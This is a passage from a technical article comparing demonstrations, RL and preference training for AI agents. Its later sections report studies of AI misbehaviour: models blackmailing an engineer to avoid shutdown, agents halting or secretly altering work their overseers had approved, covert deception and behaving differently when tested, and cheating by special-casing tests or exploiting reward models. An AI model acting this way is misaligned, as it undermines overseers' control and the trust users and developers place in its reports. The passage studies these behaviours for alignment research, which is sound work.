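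Some of the gap may also have been due to answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, one SFT-trained model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

The mathematics and card tasks don't require an agent to deal with tools or customers. The navigation task and Sokoban at least involve a series of moves, and both the failure and its remedy appear in them. For agents, the evidence therefore supports varying the instructions in demonstrations more strongly than any general ranking of SFT and RL.

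### What the student forgets

SFT and RL also differ in how much they damage a model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. RL left the older abilities nearly intact, while SFT reduced them, most sharply in mathematics.

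The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's behaviour on the new task. The researchers measured this change in behaviour by KL divergence. They used the same formula as on-policy distillation, but with the original model in place of the student and the trained model in place of the teacher. The table gives an invented example from the shop, in which the first two replies are acceptable.

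| Reply to a late refund request | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the 30-day rule, then offers store credit | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Offers store credit, then explains the rule | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Promises a card refund | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.14 | 2.33 |

Both trained models give an acceptable reply 99% of the time. RL samples replies from the model and rewards the two acceptable ones equally, so their proportions hardly change. The demonstrations happen to use the second order every time, and SFT moves the model much further than RL does because it trains the model to copy that order.

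KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SFT labels in the image experiment to minimize the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL did. How much a model forgets therefore depends more on the choice of demonstrations than on the choice of algorithm.

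Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tested instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic, but no agents. SFT caused more forgetting than RL even when the demonstrations were the student's own correct answers, collected once before training. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced the forgetting and took less computation than collecting them at every step, as RL does. Removing the explicit KL divergence penalty that many RL methods include made little difference in most of these experiments. On-policy distillation should have the same advantage as RL, since it also trains on the student's current outputs.

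### Current practice

Model developers have given conflicting advice about SFT before RL. Kang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1's 2025 report, which treats initial SFT as necessary, and Llama 4's from the same year, which warns that too much SFT may constrain RL.

Two open-weight projects from late 2026 still differed widely in how much imitation they used. Reflection gave Beam a short SFT phase on demonstrations from an earlier version of the same model, so the demonstrations were probably close to what Beam would have written anyway. The evidence about forgetting suggests that this would disturb Beam's other abilities less than copying a different model would.

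NVIDIA used far more imitation for its Nemotron models, starting in midtraining. Mixing the agent trajectories with so much other data at that stage may also limit forgetting, though the published comparisons measure success at software repair rather than forgetting.

Only a developer who already has a capable agent can use Reflection's approach. Someone training a first agent has to get demonstrations from people, programs or another model, and will often need more of them before RL has enough successes to compare.

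## Demonstrations compared with preference judgements

A developer who can't get good demonstrations may still know people who can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Suppose two agents handle the same late refund. One asks the customer before issuing store credit, and the other issues it without asking. A judge who says the first attempt is better gives the developer a *preference judgement* without having to carry out the refund.

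### How a preference trains a model

Most methods assume that each attempt has a hidden score, and that judges choose the better attempt more reliably when the scores are further apart. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives the probability that a judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ as

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give 50%, a difference of one point gives 73%, and a difference of three gives 95%. The model can't represent every set of preferences. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores fit.

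A *reward model* estimates these scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

−log σ(r(τ_w) − r(τ_l))

over the judged pairs, where τ_w is the preferred trajectory and τ_l the other one. The student then goes through RL, which maximises

E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the student before RL, usually already trained with SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is used because the reward model may be badly wrong about attempts unlike those that people judged.

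*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from 2023, does without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each trajectory a probability proportional to π_ref(τ) exp(r(τ)/β). Rearranging this gives the score as β log[π(τ)/π_ref(τ)] plus a constant, which is the same for every attempt at a given task and so cancels when two attempts are compared. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that depends only on the student and its earlier self:

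−log σ(β[log(π(τ_w)/π_ref(τ_w)) − log(π(τ_l)/π_ref(τ_l))])

Suppose the log-ratio partway through training is +2 for the refund in which the agent asks the customer and −1 for the one in which it does not. The student is then 7.4 times as likely as before to produce the first and 0.37 times as likely to produce the second. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero.

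Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.55, even though the student would have become less likely to produce the good refund. The loss also doesn't depend on how likely that refund was to begin with. If the chance was one in a million, multiplying it by 7.4 makes no practical difference.

### Two early tests at OpenAI

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. People recorded 6,209 demonstrations of this task. They also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, judging each answer and its supporting references but not the browsing that had produced them.

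The team began with behaviour cloning because GPT-3 did not know the browser's commands. It then used a reward model in two ways. In the first, the cloned agent answered each question 64 times and the reward model picked the best answer, which judges preferred to the cloned agent's ordinary answer 68% of the time. In the second, the team trained the cloned agent further with RL, and judges preferred the new agent's answers to the cloned agent's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was little better than picking the best of 64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest this was partly because RL exploited the reward model's errors. They also found that careful tuning of the cloned agent had closed much of the original gap between cloning and RL, so a comparison with a carelessly trained clone would overstate the benefit of training on preferences.

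Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. An agent that only copies people would probably not exceed 50%, although it might if it made fewer random mistakes than they do.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a similar sequence to produce InstructGPT, which responds to ordinary written requests. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to another 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, giving 6 to 36 pairs. RL used 31,000 prompts and needed no further human labels. At the largest size, judges preferred InstructGPT's responses 73% of the time over those of the model trained only on demonstrations.

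In both projects, the preference-trained model had also learned from the demonstrations. The results therefore show that preference training can improve a model after imitation, but not that a judgement is more useful than a demonstration. The judgements were also noisy, since two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time in each project.

### Comparing whole trajectories

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes ETO, a method that applies DPO to whole trajectories, which can include dozens of actions. After SFT on expert trajectories, the student attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the result. If the student's score differs from the expert's, the two trajectories form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. If both succeed, the developer discards the pair. The student trained on these pairs can then repeat the process with its new failures.

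The table shows average scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last two columns are for unfamiliar versions of the tasks.

| Training after SFT | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| More SFT, adding the student's successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| RL | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Adding the student's successes helped very little, while pairing its failures with the expert's successes helped on all three tasks. This is good evidence that failures contain useful information that is missing from successes. The poor result for RL is less informative, because the researchers attribute it to unstable training, and Zhen and colleagues later used RL after SFT on ALFWorld with great success.

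ETO takes its preferences from the environment's score, without human judgement, so they miss whatever the score misses. If the shop's score depends only on the database, a refund issued without asking scores the same as the expert's refund. A human judge could have seen the difference, but ETO discards the tied pair, which would have taught the student to ask.

A verdict on a whole trajectory also doesn't show which step decided it. If two refund attempts are identical up to the offer of store credit, DPO's terms for those steps cancel, but every token after the attempts diverge affects the loss. The student becomes less likely to skip the question, but also less likely to write the harmless closing message that followed.

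One remedy is to compare single steps. At each point in the expert's trajectory, the student takes its own action and finishes the task, and the developer compares the result with the expert's. Judging an action reliably takes more than five such completions. If an action leads to success half the time, an estimate of its success rate from five completions has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

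*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds comparisons between groups of actions. GPT-4o divides the expert's trajectory into subtasks, such as finding an apple and then heating it. For each subtask, the student produces an alternative of the same length from the same starting point, and the method estimates how good each version is from five completions. Training begins with short groups in which the expert's version is clearly better, then adds longer groups and pairs closer in quality. The full method, *hierarchical preference learning*, combines comparisons of groups, steps and whole trajectories. It also keeps the ordinary imitation loss, which helps stop the expert's trajectory from becoming less likely.

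With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score across household tasks, shopping and database queries was 60.9 after SFT, 63.5 with ETO, 63.8 with step comparisons and 67.3 with the full method. Removing the group comparisons hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds. Where the groups begin and end seems to matter less, since cutting the trajectory every three steps gave 66.3.

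### Is judging easier than doing?

People usually justify collecting preferences by arguing that judges can recognise good work that they could not produce. But judging can still be slow. In WebGPT, a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, because judges had to check each claim against the references. For computer use, judging can take longer than demonstrating. Reviewers for OSReward spent about eight times as long on each attempt as OpenCUA's annotators spent recording a task.

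Judging may also be easier for a model to learn. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model and then using RL tends to beat direct methods such as DPO. This is surprising because the reward model learns only from people's judgements, so it can't hold more information about their preferences than those judgements contain. The student's new attempts add none, because the reward model scores them, not a person. The paper proves that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, chiefly that every possible reward model corresponds to a possible policy and that training finds the best one.

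The results differed in practice when Swamy and colleagues trained small models to summarise Reddit posts. One summariser learned by DPO directly from human comparisons. For another, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The second summariser's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less of the data. Applying the second procedure to the first summariser improved it further without any new human judgements.

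Swamy and colleagues favour a *generation-verification gap* as the explanation, meaning that checking a solution is simpler than producing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from few comparisons, and RL can then find behaviour that satisfies it. The extra stage takes more computation and adds no information, but it limits the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

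Several experiments support this account. A reward model much smaller than the student picked good summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice hardly helped, so the amount of practice is an unlikely explanation. In two other tests, judging should have been no easier than writing. The two-stage method's advantage shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It disappeared when the score measured word overlap with a particular human summary, because a judge would have to know that summary and could then simply write it out.

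However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges part of the explanation. A student trained by DPO can also serve as a judge, with its log-ratios as scores, but it usually judges less well than a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the student having to learn the harder job of generating. The 2025 paper proves that the student can rank correct answers above wrong ones without learning to generate them, because it only needs to make the correct answers more likely by some constant factor. An increase from one in a million to three in a million may be enough, and the student will still almost never write a correct answer. In an experiment with routes that visit every point of a network once, small models learned to recognise correct routes without learning to produce them.

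So something else must explain at least part of DPO's weakness as a judge. The generation-verification gap is still the best explanation for the two cases in which the advantage disappeared. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage on long agent tasks, but they tested only summaries.

### Facts that the student does not know

John Schulman, who worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT, gave a different argument against relying on imitation in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, cited in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Suppose an expert correctly answers a question from memory, but the model being trained does not know the answer. Training makes the model more likely to write that answer, and over many such examples it can learn to give specific, confident answers whether or not it knows them. If the expert instead writes "I don't know" to a question the model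 could have answered, the model learns to withhold answers it knows. The expert can't reliably avoid both errors because she doesn't know what the model knows.

The problem resembles the one with Ortega and colleagues' expert, who had been told which box held the prize. In the shop, an experienced support worker may quote the 30-day limit from memory, without opening the refund policy. A student that copies her learns to do the same, even in shops whose policy it has never seen.

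RL can adjust to the student's knowledge. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the student has more than a 75% chance of being right. The student can learn when to answer from its own results, without a list of the facts it has learned.

Later experiments support the first part of the argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the others, and its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion as it learned them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly damaged what a model had learned about others in pretraining, while the model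 learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented the damage.

The evidence that preferences solve the problem is weaker. Judges can penalise a false statement only if they notice it, and Nakano and colleagues found that their labellers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. WebGPT also almost always answered questions designed to invite common misconceptions, sometimes from unreliable sources, whereas GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of them when its prompt encouraged caution. WebGPT was still more truthful overall. Preference training can also teach models to flatter. According to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), both people and preference models tend to favour agreeable answers over truthful ones.

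Schulman's argument therefore supports rewarding correct answers more strongly than it supports using preferences in general. Developers can also fix the demonstrations. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) proposes that SFT examples include only facts the base model has already learned. An agent can also look facts up. If the support worker opens the refund policy before quoting it, the demonstration shows where the 30 days came from, and the student can learn to check.

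### What demonstrations supply

A judgement between two attempts carries at most one bit of information, and less when judges disagree. A demonstration carries more. If each of the refund's five steps has four plausible actions, the demonstration identifies one of 1,024 sequences, which is ten bits. It also shows which action belongs at each step, so there is no need to work out which steps in a long trajectory made it succeed or fail.

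Demonstrations can also teach actions that the student would never try. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, applied DPO to base models without any SFT. This achieved little on school mathematics, even with 10,000 examples. The preferred answers set out their reasoning step by step, while the base model often replied with a single word or phrase, and DPO discourages large departures from the original model. Using a tenth of the budget for SFT first largely solved the problem. Larger models eventually improved with DPO alone on tasks that depended more on style, such as summarising. An agent's tool calls are probably more like the mathematics, because a base model that has never seen the refund tool is unlikely to write a valid command for it by chance.

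Plain SFT also involves no learned score for the student to exploit. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty. InstructGPT then hedged on easy questions, including what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, and the team suspects that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. Nakano and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which an agent that can fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a convincing reference for its own answer. RL would probably reinforce this behaviour if the agent happened to try it, even if no demonstrator ever had. Demonstrations do not rule out this kind of cheating, as the hacks in Countdown-Code showed, but a developer can inspect them before training begins.

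### Turning demonstrations into rewards

ETO gets preferences from demonstrations by setting the expert's attempt against the student's. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and uses demonstrations to train a reward model. In one common form, the reward model and the student pull in opposite directions:

max over r, min over π of E_expert[r(τ)] − E_π[r(τ)]

The reward model learns to score the expert's trajectories above the student's, and the student learns to produce trajectories that score closer to the expert's. The student trains on its own attempts, which also reduces covariate shift.

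Two papers apply this idea to written reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains models from expert demonstrations on tasks that have no automatic check. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learned reward can also rank several answers when the model is in use, which SFT alone does not allow.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps the automatic check and adds a *discriminator*, a model trained to tell the student's outputs from the demonstrations. The student earns reward for passing the check and for producing outputs that are hard to tell from the expert's. In three domains, accuracy improved as much as with the check alone, while the outputs were more varied and contained fewer reward hacks. In the refund example, the check could confirm the $80 in the database, and the discriminator might learn that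 the experts always ask first.

This brings back a learned score and some of the risks of preference training. The discriminator has to keep learning as the student changes, which makes training unstable. The team reduced this instability but did not eliminate it. The discriminator's input features also affect what the student copies. If they capture tone but not the order of events, the student may learn to sound like a support worker but still skip the question.

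### What the same budget buys

Raghavendra and colleagues did more than 1,000 training runs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons. The totals ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best mixtures contained more comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations worked as well as training on 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

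These budgets count examples. A budget in dollars would favour comparisons even more, because GPT-4o produced the mathematics data at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. The difference is smaller for human work, judging by WebGPT, where a demonstration took 15 minutes and a comparison 10.

WebGPT's figures also allow a rough estimate for an agent. Its final reward models were trained on about 16,000 comparisons, which took about 2,700 hours at 10 minutes each. In that time, the same people could have recorded about 10,700 more demonstrations, bringing the total to 2.7 times the original number. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the demonstrations raised the cloned agent's score by about 0.13 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If that trend continued, judges would prefer the better-trained clone to the original about 55% of the time. The comparisons achieved 58% through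 RL, and 68% when the agent could answer each question 64 times. Comparisons are still more effective on this estimate, but by only a few percentage points unless the agent can make many attempts at every question.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human preference example at about $1.30 and a model-made one at one or two cents. They trained three open models on each kind of data, using SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO. With model-made data, spending a few hundred dollars achieved most of the possible improvement, after which results levelled off or declined. Human data matched model-made data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and for only two of the three models. It did not match it on summarising at any budget.

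Small amounts of human data could do harm. Training on 230 human examples cut one model's win rate on summaries from 41% to 20%, and the model needed about 6,000 examples to recover. Splitting the money between the two sources did not beat the better source alone. A language model judged all these results. Such a judge may favour text written by other models, but this one agreed with Banerjee and colleagues' own verdicts about as often as two of them agreed with each other.

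This evidence doesn't settle whether demonstrations or preference judgements are the better use of a budget for long agent tasks, because the two budget studies used short written answers and WebGPT's judges ignored the browsing. A developer can better estimate the cost of each by timing a few people as they carry out the task and as they compare finished attempts. Developers usually have to decide how much of each to buy, because preference training works best on a model that has already learned the basics by imitation.

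| | Demonstrations | Preference judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the annotator must be able to do | Complete the task | Recognise the better attempt |
| Information in each example | A target for every action | One verdict on two attempts |
| Actions the student never takes | Can teach them directly | Can hardly teach them |
| Mistakes to avoid | Mostly absent | Present in the rejected attempts |
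| Usual limit on quality | The expert's skill, unless the developer filters the attempts | The judge's ability to spot better work |
| Main danger | The student copies bad habits, or claims knowledge it lacks | The student flatters the judge or exploits the reward model |
| Long tasks | Every step has its own target | Comparison is slow, and the decisive step is unclear |
| Conditions that favour it | A small budget, unfamiliar tools, or work that is quicker to do than to review | A larger budget, a student that sometimes succeeds, and quality that is easier to recognise than to produce |

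## Teaching good conduct by demonstration

A demonstration gives the student every action to imitate, but not the motive behind it. One support worker may ask for a customer's consent before issuing store credit because the money is the customer's, while another may ask only because a supervisor reads the transcripts. The recordings are the same in both cases, so they don't determine what the student will do when a supervisor is unlikely to look.

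Developers can add demonstrations for the cases they think of, but an agent with access to email, files and payments will meet others. How it acts in those cases depends on whether it learned anything from the demonstrations about why the recorded conduct was good.

### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies could protect themselves or their goals by doing something clearly wrong. In one, an agent facing shutdown found emails about an engineer's affair, and some models, including Claude 4, used the affair for blackmail. Anthropic calls such behaviour *agentic misalignment*.

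*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train harmful behavior out of Claude. The researchers ran three tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before further training, it did so 22% of the time on average.

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a goal for the assistant and an unethical way to reach it. A model judge removed every response in which the assistant chose the unethical way. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, although each showed the right decision in a situation much like the test. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, a kind of reward model, was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues think that the preference model was poor at judging good behaviour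 in such situations, as Claude itself was at the time.

The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave in a conversation. The best instruction asked the model to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and respect human decisions. The team deleted the instruction before training, so the student's training data contained only the scenario and the response. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation than the earlier ones, which often ignored the temptation. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

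In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should set it, and suggests ways to speed up their approvals. The assistant has no tools in these conversations and is never in danger of shutdown.

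| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the below | | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | | 19% |

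The last row comes from an ablation. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it and answered it. It then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Skipping the revision of the questions raised the misalignment rate to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Skipping the rewriting of the answers raised it to 19%, barely better than no extra training, so discussing dilemmas was not enough to produce the improvement.

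Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a demonstration matter more than the actions. Their results are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instruction and the rewriting may also have changed the answers' tone, quality and readiness to defer to people. A stricter test would train on the same answers with only the explanations removed. These reasons were the ones Claude gave to the user, since the team had switched off its private reasoning in these datasets.

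### Tests unlike the training

A low score on the three tests is weaker evidence of good conduct if the model has trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used a broader automated assessment. On its overall measure of misbehaviour, the advice model did better than models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Similarly, among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

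The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. With enough of them, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. To see whether RL would undo these gains, the team took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them already trained on the documents, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The three kept their advantage over the fourth. This was a fairly easy test, since the rewards encouraged the same kind of conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

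OpenAI got a less encouraging result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. It trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. Both copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. They still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but on tests of agents they scored about the same as each other and as a model that had been trained on neither set. OpenAI's documents described AI in general, while Anthropic's described a particular character that later training also reinforced, which may explain part of the difference between the two companies' results.

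Anthropic wrote the constitution, chose the tests, and trained and scored its own models, so the results need outside confirmation, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. New tests have also found new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research project that would remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent. The agent had objected, but the project's leader had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. All four models came after Anthropic adopted the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*.

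These models told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, partly by trying them on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they do show that an agent can score near zero on the blackmail test and still override its instructions for its own reasons.

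### Rules that disappear from the prompt

OpenAI had already tried to teach the reasons along with the behaviour. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that the company used for its o1 models. A reasoning model receives a user's request x together with the relevant safety rules s, and writes its reasoning z and answer y. A reward model that can read the rules filters the results. Training then minimises

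−log π(z, y | x), where the model wrote (z, y) with both s and x in view

The student has to produce the same reasoning without seeing the rules, so it learns to recall them. RL follows, with the same reward model scoring the answers. Anthropic's deleted instruction works much the same way, except that the reasons appear in the visible answer.

OpenAI reported that o1 refused more disguised harmful requests than GPT-4o and fewer harmless ones. The two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method contributed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, comes closer to showing this. It used the method to teach o3 and o4-mini a short set of rules against deceiving people. Across 26 kinds of test built separately by other researchers, the rate of *covert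 actions*, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

On conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measures use different methods, but the models' awareness of being tested may explain some of the gap. Training made the models more likely to notice a test. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

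An independent study found that models trained on safe reasoning can keep some of their old unsafe tendencies. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by other models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a model had failed on the first try, more than half of its answers were safe. The unsafe answers were closer than the safe ones to the model's state before training, as measured by its internal activations. Choosing the answer least similar to that earlier state cut the success of attacks on three tests by 28% to 35% after SFT and by 22% to 48% after RL.

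### The same demonstrations, different principles

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from the problem shown by the two support workers, where several principles can explain the same behaviour. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

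Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why this works. If v₁ and v₂ are two values and D is the set of demonstrations, then

P(v₁ | D) / P(v₂ | D) = [P(v₁) / P(v₂)] × [P(D | v₁) / P(D | v₂)]

Both values predict the cheese conversations equally well, so the last factor is 1 and the student keeps whatever preference it already had between them, which the documents can change.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification that explains, for example, how fear of being replaced can distort judgement. They trained models first on documents about the specification and then on short conversations that followed it. Their baseline was the SFT stage of deliberative alignment alone.

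| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the below | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage depends on how many demonstrations the developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000. At the upper end, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misalignment with or without the documents, because the test had become too easy to show a difference between the methods.

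They also tested what the documents should contain by adding either reasons or more detailed rules to a list of five rules. With the five rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B twisted a rule to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding detailed rules cut this to 12%, and adding reasons cut it to 2%. Likewise, if the shop told its agent why customers must agree to store credit, the agent would be less likely to treat silence as agreement.

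A few badly chosen demonstrations can undo all this. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 demonstrations of assigning ships to trade routes. In every demonstration, the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter.

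In a sense, the model's inference was correct. Those 164 cases were the only ones in which the two motives led to different actions, and the demonstrations followed the profit motive every time. Even if each were only twice as likely under the profit motive, together they would shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁶⁴, or about 10⁴⁹, far more than any documents could offset. In practice, the developer might not notice the change, because the retrained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about its values.

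Baines and colleagues also found that explaining rules is a weak substitute for giving examples of them. In another experiment, the final demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed the other two in 53% of cases if it had read documents about the charter and in 19% if it had not. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described these two rules but contained no examples of anyone following them. The documents also had less influence when the researchers replaced SFT with RL on the ambiguous cases. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose profit.

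### Correct answers, unwanted habits

Written reasons can also teach a bad lesson even when the action they accompany is correct. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests anyway, and 28% of its solutions cheated.

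The researchers used a prompt that encouraged cheating to generate ten solutions to each problem. They kept only the honest solutions, which they checked with a model and by hand, leaving 146 examples. They then removed the prompt from these examples and trained GPT-4o-mini on them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training, although every answer it had trained on was honest. When the researchers left the prompt in during training, cheating fell.

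Their explanation is that the model copied the reasoning as well as the answers. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. One discussed working around the wrong test before settling on a plan to "implement the correct logic first". Without the prompt, nothing in the input accounted for this interest in the tests, so the model learned to show it unprompted. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the demonstrations contained actual hacks.

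Among other models, the same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a great deal to begin with, cheat less. All of them still cheated more than they did after training with the prompt left in. Other researchers offered further explanations. One was that filtering had favoured problems where cheating is awkward, so the surviving examples taught the model to think about cheating wherever it could. The original team replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest solution even where cheating was common. Another explanation was that training on a model's outputs after deleting the prompt transfers the prompt's influence, whatever the outputs contain. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help to separate these explanations, but the team had not yet done so.

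The result is small, comes from one kind of task, and points in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Both teams generated responses under an instruction, filtered them by outcome, and deleted the instruction before training. The student then behaved more like a model given that instruction, whether it called for honesty or for passing the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also used the effect in reverse by placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training, which lowered misalignment further.

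### Traits hidden in unrelated data

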